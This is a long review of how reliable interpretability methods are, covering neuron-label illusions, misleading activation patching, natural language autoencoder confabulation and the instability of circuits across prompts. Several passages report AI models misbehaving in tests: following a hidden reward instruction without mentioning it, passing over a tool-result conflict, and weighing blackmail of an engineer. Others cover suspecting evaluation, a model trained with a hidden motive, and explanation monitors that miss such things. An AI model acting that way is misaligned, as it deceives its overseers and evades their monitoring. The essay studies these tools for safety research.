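*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic warning about samples of text. It examines the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from online novels described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each set on its own would have supported a confident label.

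To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sentences in groups of ten, without knowing whether a group contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top groups came from neurons and others from random directions in activation space.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Groups | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
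| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

The second row is the most damaging because, if an arbitrary direction produces patterns as often as a neuron does, a pattern among a neuron's top sentences is no reason to think the neuron stands for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences, with similar ones close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

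Checking either a second dataset or a random direction would have caught the problem. Some patterns do hold up in a second dataset. For 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, and 7.4% of pairs met this criterion in both the novels and the Wikipedia set.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word. It argues that its findings may escape the illusion because these neurons' top prompts came from at least two parts of The Pile, a deliberately varied collection of text. It concedes that a neuron whose top prompts all came from one part could still mislead. Counting sources takes almost no effort, and it would be just as useful for SAE features, which people also usually label from top passages. If most of the top passages for "user is a beginner" came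 from a programming forum, the label would be a poor guide to what the feature does when someone asks a chatbot about bread.

### An intervention that works for the wrong reason

Intervening on the model deals with many of these problems, but an intervention can produce the predicted output without acting on the mechanism the model normally uses. The standard example, from 2023, concerns patching along a direction. In this method, the researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, using the corresponding part from another run.

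Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three internal values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

0 × (first value) + 2 × (second value) + 1 × (third value)

which is just *x*. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input through.

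Suppose the input is 1, so the internal values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in activations from a run on 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the run on 5. The researcher then patches along the diagonal between the first and second values instead. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value and not at all in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch works, although the network never uses the second value to carry information. It works because the first value differed between the two runs and the second, normally dormant, changed the output.

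They then found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had traced how it keeps track of which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as desired. They applied it to a block of neurons that had seemed to play almost no part in the task, and to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer revises. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the model favors neither name on average, and above that it favors the wrong one.

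| Place | Whole activation | Trained direction | Trained direction, minus the part that cannot reach the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole block of neurons slightly increased the network's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. When they did the same for a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remained. They expect the problem to be common in such blocks, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in the block they studied can't affect later layers.

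Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent things. They argue that even a direction everyone accepts can fail when its unreadable part is removed. In the small network, removing that part from the third value's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives 1.8 instead of 5.

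That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its shorter length. Patching along a direction requires rescaling it to length one, which gives 5 again. The remainder of the misleading diagonal also gives 5 when rescaled, because only one direction in this network reaches the output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works, and Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the example's directions artificial.

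Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the experiments. Patching the trained direction in the block of neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to the same behavior, so a consistent partial shift can matter. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will fit that pair and probably no other. The same objection applies to any case finding that uses a trained direction, because success shows very little if the direction was trained and tested on the same conversation.

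Later studies suggest that the problem is not limited to DAS. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the network's normal range, and gives synthetic examples in which this activates a hidden pathway and still yields the expected behaviour. Unnatural activations don't prove that an intervention is misleading, though. In the small network, no input produces either (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5), yet the patch that produced (1, 0, 5) was the faithful one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by adding to real models pathways that do nothing on ordinary prompts, so that researchers know which interventions succeed by the wrong route and can score methods for detecting them.

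*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers the most practical check, which is to compare the effect of each trained direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the output by 4 and one part moves it by 12, the rest must move it back by about 8. On film reviews in a small Qwen model, a direction trained with the usual objective moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces, so a bigger effect is not better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

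By this standard, the direction in GPT-2's block of neurons fails, with an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole block. Even the trained direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, exceeds the whole by 17 points. The check can also miss a misleading direction. In the small network, the misleading diagonal and the whole activation both give 5, so the diagonal passes. The check doesn't cover steering, where there may be no second run to copy from. For steering results such as Lindsey and colleagues' synonym features, a reader needs to know the lowest strength that changed the answer to judge whether the model normally works that way.

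## How far can a generated text explanation of one conversation be trusted?

A generated explanation is a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence for them. It usually gets the general subject of a text right but often gets the details wrong. Its description of the model's reasoning is harder to check, and a researcher who wants to rely on it still needs a separate experiment.

### From an activation to text and back

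A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

Let *h* be the activation, scaled to length one, *z* the explanation and *R*(*z*) the reconstructor's output. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

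*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, since training makes an explanation more likely if the reconstructor did well with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

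Nothing in the loss requires an explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into garble while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore added a first training stage based on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet stops. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This stage brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and a second stage of training on reconstruction raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during the second stage keeps the writing close to the style learned in the first stage.

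The verbalizer learns to describe a model's activations by imitating another model that was given the text but not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. If an explanation from the invented programming conversation contained the phrase "user seems new to coding", the phrase might reflect either the activation or what Opus 4.5 tends to write about people who ask basic questions.

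### Two cases that start from one transcript

The first case revisits the carrot-and-rabbit rhyme, this time in Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model had written its second line, the explanation repeatedly mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". They count the steering as successful about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

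This supports a single-case claim, though a weaker one than "the model's plan for 'rabbit' produced the rhyme". The researchers point out that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have promoted that word. When they replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The Opus NLA may therefore have been built for the wrong layer.

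Another experiment avoids the problem with the word "mouse". A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering with an edit that changed "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not add the word "odd". The researchers take this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a mere representation of the instructions would respond to the steering in the same way. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt and apparently does not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

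In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the explanations already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. This case is more useful than the first because the researchers followed it up in three ways.

| Check | Result | Claim it supports |
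|---|---|---|
| Change "vodka" to "champagne" | The model still replied in Russian | Single-case: in this conversation, the switch did not depend on the word "vodka" |
| Read explanations from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language | References to the eventual language appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero | Existence, in five conversations |
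| Search the training data | Some prompts had been translated into English, but their replies had not | General: a reason why this model switches languages across many conversations |

The five transcripts only slightly support the claim that the representation of "Russian" plays a general role, because the researchers picked them for their language switches. In none of the three checks did the researchers suppress this representation to see whether the reply changed, so even the claim that it caused the switch in a single conversation hasn't been tested directly. The transcripts and checks also provide no evidence about other models.

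The training data is the best evidence of the three because anyone can inspect it without trusting the NLA. It explains a behaviour rather than the role of a component, and the full test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples. But it is enough for a developer who wants to fix the problem. The explanations were valuable because they suggested where to look.

### How often the explanations are wrong

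Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each verifiable claim in the explanations against that text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

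The researchers therefore recommend reading for themes rather than details, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They compared explanations across the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true.

Both rules help, but even a theme is unsupported about a third of the time. Repetition is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the explanations aren't independent. Neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and go through the same verbalizer, so any bias in the verbalizer will recur.

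Applying the rules also takes judgement. In one test, a user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, a rigged tool returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and was not planning to deceive anyone. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, which explains where the number came from but doesn't settle what the references to deception meant.

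Anthropic's released NLAs for smaller open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four of them and found that the input text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations. When one input text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation correctly referred to somebody's real name but offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Such explanations are still informative, since a judge who saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

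Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues, who retrained NLAs for three open models, found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and judges, so both results may be right, but neither gives reason to expect that a higher FVE will bring more truthful explanations.

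### Why reconstruction does not validate an explanation

A high FVE does not show that an explanation is true, because the reconstructor can recover much of an activation from false text. In an independent experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another starting from deliberately bad summaries. They had asked Claude to write these summaries as nonsense that was related to each text but false. The usual NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, even though a judge found 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible, meaning that they were not true of the text.

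Training on reconstruction did little to correct the bad start, raising the share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In the ordinary NLA, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Part of the reason may be that both NLAs usually got the last token of the text right. An NLA whose initial summaries described only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, so the remaining paragraphs may add little to the score. False claims can also carry information, because if the verbalizer always wrote about bread when the text was about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "bread" means dogs.

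*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that an explanation's words mean what a reader takes them to mean. If someone swaps "Texas" and "California" in every explanation and has the reconstructor swap them back before it reads, the reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but a human reader gets the wrong state every time. The same holds for any consistent relabelling.

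In the Qwen experiment, training did remove some irrelevant content that the verbalizer had learned from the initial summaries. In one version, every initial summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of the second stage. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, and the share of explanations mentioning the city fell to 0.6% within 200 of the 780 training steps. Explanations have a limited length, so words that carry no information about the activation waste space.

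This is reassuring about biases that are the same in every explanation, but not about biases that vary with the text. If the initial summaries had described every polite reply as an attempt to hide irritation, the phrase "hiding irritation" would help the reconstructor recognise polite replies, and training might well keep it. The experiment was also limited to one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more plausible claims, but its FVE is only 0.61, so FVE is no guide to which of two NLAs to believe.

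Two other experiments tested which words the reconstructor depends on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test missed many claims that did matter. In an experiment on a larger Qwen model, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once cut the FVE by 0.22, although about 90% of them were already false. Replacing the abstract content cut it by 0.07. The two experiments' results are compatible if the details are redundant, so that changing one has little effect but changing all of them has a larger one. Either way, a reader can't use the reconstructor to tell true claims from false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims individually, true ones mattered more on average,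 but the pattern was too noisy to rely on in a single transcript.

### Claims about the model's reasoning

These error rates all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but people want NLAs mainly for claims about what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld invent an example explanation with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. The second could then be true, false or missing without much effect on the score. An intervention could test whether it is true.

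They add that Anthropic's advice to confirm findings by other methods works best for the findings that least need confirmation. Researchers can test a claim about rhyme or language switching, but they may have nothing to compare the explanation with when it describes a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion.

Suspicion of being tested is the main example. Anthropic reports that explanations indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. The rate also moved in the expected direction when researchers steered the model or rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would move in the same way. This objection seems right, especially for the benchmark, where one of the phrases counted as awareness was only a remark that the task matched the benchmark's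 format, which a model could recognise without believing that it was being watched.

An explanation that leaves something out is weak evidence that the model wasn't thinking about it. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but the explanations of the tokens next to those words showed no sign of this suspicion.

Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader choose between rival accounts of a conversation. Each set contained the true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two altered claims. A judge given evidence from the wrong conversation scores 0%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. A language model that read the transcript scored 92% to 100%. With only the NLA's explanation, it scored 12% for one model under study and about 25% for another. The explanations were much more useful for identifying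 which conversation they came from. This fits how NLAs learn, since training rewards recovering one activation but does not require the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false story.

Researchers can read the transcript for any facts it contains. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript does not settle. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

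Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor any of their improvements to the method made the explanations better at showing whether a hint had changed the answer. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with Denamganaï's classifier, although the tests and models differ. Whatever the cause, the limitation is serious for case findings, because "the hint made the model give this answer" is a claim about a single case.

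The same work contains some of the better evidence for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the explanations revealed information that the model had but did not report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Anthropic's auditing game also supports the use of NLAs. An automated investigator without access to the training data looked for the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. Most investigations still failed, but a fourfold improvement is useful when searching for hypotheses.

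### Asking a question instead

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on several kinds of task, including answering questions, classification and predicting surrounding text. In one demonstration, a model had learned to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the word and the hinting game.

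An oracle is convenient for a researcher who already has a hypothesis, but the question can suggest the answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may give a plausible reply without drawing on the activation. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's explanation is therefore better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one about a reply about electronic locks, its answer was an invented story about a memorable brand name. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better ones may be less prone to this. In Denamganaï's test with rival accounts, a judge using an oracle's answers scored 19%, so switching tools did not solve the problem there.

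### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the loss. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, a true statement that it is horizontal rules out two of the four directions. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the statement earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards explanations that help a model remove it, so partial information like this is rewarded. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

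| Model under study | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful for predicting the text, but most of their claims still lacked support.

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study by training it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On a small Pythia model, a separate classifier could then recover those facts reliably and catch false claims about them, but a new verbalizer stated the facts correctly less than half the time. The method would not help someone investigating a finished chatbot, and it covers only facts the developer chose in advance.

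A simpler approach is to reward true statements directly. In the experiment on the larger Qwen model, the researcher added a reward for explanations whose names and numbers appear in the text. The share of names and numbers that appeared there rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Good reconstruction evidently did not require false details.

When Bazzani and Mossing had a language-model judge reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The supervised one wrote "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but not much use to an investigator. Applying the reward only in a short final phase made claims substantially more accurate with little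 extra vagueness. But the judge could compare claims only with the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed neither to reward nor to penalise claims about the model's inner state, so the improvement in accuracy is little evidence about those claims, which are the hardest to check.

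## How much does a component's role change from one input to another?

The size of a component's effect can vary a lot between similar prompts, and standard methods often find different circuits when the data change slightly. This doesn't always mean the model is doing something different, because circuits made of different parts can do the same job when only the vocabulary changes. Changes in the form of a prompt, or in the course of a conversation, are more likely to change what a component does.

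### Measuring the variation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for edges, the connections that carry information from one attention head or block of neurons to another. They start with the effect of patching one edge on one prompt:

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) = *Y*(*x*, edge *e* as on *x*′) − *Y*(*x*, edge *e* as on *x*)

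Here *x* is the prompt, *x*′ is an altered version of it, and *Y* is a measure of the output. The score is the effect *E* defined earlier, with its sign reversed and the replacement value taken from *x*′. In the earlier example of Mary, John and the milk, if the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 units before the patch and by 2 after it, the edge's score is −1.

The average of *S* over many pairs of prompts is the edge's mean effect, μ. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. Two invented edges show what it adds:

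| Edge | Scores on four prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −3, −1, −3 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1, −5, 1, −5 | −2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The averages are the same, but on half of the prompts edge B works against the right answer. (A high CV can also be harmless, since an edge with a mean close to zero will have one even if it never matters much.)

Méloux and colleagues compare circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

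### What the study found

The study covers three tasks: the Mary and John task, choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and completing a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. The models are GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

Exact scores require separate runs of the model for every edge and prompt, so the researchers computed them only for GPT-2 small, on two of the tasks. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of prompts will give a score more than 50% away from the mean, but only about 2% will give one with the opposite sign from the mean. With edge attribution patching, a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so under the same assumption at least 16% of prompts would give a score with the opposite sign.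 Much of the variation seen with the fast method may therefore come from the method itself.

The researchers then searched for circuits in 100 bootstrap resamples, each drawn at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They did the same with new datasets and with paraphrased prompts. They did not paraphrase the verb task, so the last column compares only the five model-task combinations found in all three conditions.

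| What changed | Mean overlap, as reported | Mean overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges, which is more than the index might suggest. The index is still well below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

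Resampling the old data changed the circuits more than collecting new data did, which is odd because a bootstrap resample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. On the Mary and John task, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap condition, but on only 15% with new datasets, so the two conditions probably differed in more than the resampling. On the verb task, the Llama circuits' answers differed from the full models' on about three quarters of inputs in both conditions. Instability in circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour has no stable mechanism. At the other extreme, GPT-2 small scored a perfect 1.00 on the verb task, where its circuit was a single edge.

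Changing the method had the largest effect. On the year task, two versions of the fast method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so neither was clearly better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a similar problem in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than circuits found by one method for different tasks (0.56).

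When Méloux and colleagues varied data and method together for GPT-2 small on the year task, the 330 resulting circuits contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges in total. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

### What follows for a single prompt

This variation between prompts weakens the inference that an edge that mattered on one prompt matters for the task in general, though it doesn't undermine an exact measurement on that one prompt.

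A score from a fast approximation is less reliable, even for the one prompt it was computed on. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes cases where a circuit found on a question failed to reproduce the model's performance on that question, while circuits found on paraphrases of it succeeded. Small errors in the scores had changed which edges were included in the circuit. Researchers can address this by patching the edges that the approximation selects and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

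Better approximations can also make circuits more consistent across samples. The usual method changes the input from *x*′ to *x* in small steps and averages an edge's influence over them, as if the edge's activation changed equally at each step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each step by how much the activation changed. On four models, the circuits they found in separate samples overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more.

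The plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* warns that two researchers studying the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions". They could easily list different edges, but their conclusions would differ only if the two lists described different computations, which an overlap score can't show. In the paper, Méloux and colleagues say that some of the instability may come from small samples and approximation error. They add that their tasks follow simple rules and that results may differ on open-ended text.

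### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits compute different things. They used a copying task in which the model should write "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

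Average overlap ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest, and circuits for the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits for different bands. When the researchers took edges that appeared in only one condition and added them to a shared core, the accuracy gain on the other conditions' words was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition's own words. This suggests that low overlap alone is weak evidence that rare and common words go through partly different mechanisms. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

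A test that can't detect differences would also have found none, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with two rules. One cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". They first confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the networks, and their circuit analysis then detected the difference.

The copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. The study is good evidence that low overlap between circuits doesn't prove a difference in mechanism, at least for a simple task in which only the vocabulary changes.

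### When the form of the prompt changes

Changing the form of a prompt has a larger effect. Wu and colleagues traced a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, but the patch encouraged singular verbs instead.

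Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, provide stronger evidence because they tested whether each circuit worked on other versions of the same task. The versions differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, and the models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Of 136 pairs of circuits, both circuits worked on the other's version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Average overlap was almost the same when both worked (0.54) as when only one did (0.55), so overlap was again a poor guide to function.

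One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. A researcher who had studied only questions about the first object would have found the circuit convincing and had no sign that it was limited.

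Averaging over many prompts can hide changes in a component's role from one kind of prompt to another. Rai and colleagues mixed box questions with addition problems and found a single Llama circuit that recovered 92% of the model's behaviour on addition and 70% on boxes. Yet the circuit for addition alone was worse than useless on boxes. A claim that a component has a general role therefore needs results for each kind of prompt as well as a good average.

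Even a component that appears in every circuit may respond to different information from one prompt to another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced one attention head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name to the output. When the right name came second in the opening pair of names, the head used a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the head used more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the labels, so they are only suggestive, but the incoming signals differed measurably. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead of name order, so researchers can't assume they know in advance which differences between prompts will matter.

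*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that mildly rephrasing a rating instruction changed circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B about as much as resampling the data did. In one case, the original and reworded circuits shared about 75% of their edges (Jaccard index), compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same data.

### Same role, different strength

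A component can also keep its role while its strength varies. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For example, on "The capital city of Japan is", the output of one such head translates to "cities". On average, 73% of these heads were shared between prompts that gave an instruction and prompts that gave examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words fitted the task on a tenth of the prompts.

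The experiments are stronger evidence than the overlap. Copying the heads' average activations into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" raised accuracy by similar amounts, whichever style of prompt the activations came from. The heads were less active on prompts the model got wrong, and strengthening them corrected some of the errors. An edge's score could therefore vary widely between prompts because a model applies the same mechanism more or less strongly.

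The stability of a component's role also depends on the component's size. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani listed the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They then measured what share of each list consisted of components that were listed for at least half of the prompts. The median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but 3.9% for individual neurons.

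The stable parts were mostly general-purpose. Removing a task's own heads and blocks reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, so the few that recurred were important to their own task, although they made up little of what was active on any one prompt.

Preliminary results for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were close to those for neurons, which matters because most case findings concern features. Even if the "user is a beginner" feature is correctly labeled and important in one conversation, it may well be unimportant in most others of the same kind.

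### Over a long conversation

Most of these studies use prompts of a sentence or two. Longer conversations are harder to study, partly because attribution graphs with a node for every feature at every token become unwieldy. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) proposes graphs of whole turns instead.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed several conversations to the model and tested the direction after each turn. In one conversation the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in another it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

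The direction still separated true answers from false ones on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, so that false answers looked true. When the script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories presented as fiction had much less effect.

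The model's answers also changed, with its accuracy on questions about chakras falling from 78% to zero, so the direction may track what suits the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that it tracks whatever answer the model has been told to give. They included prompts in the training data that told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. The direction still reversed in the later conversations.

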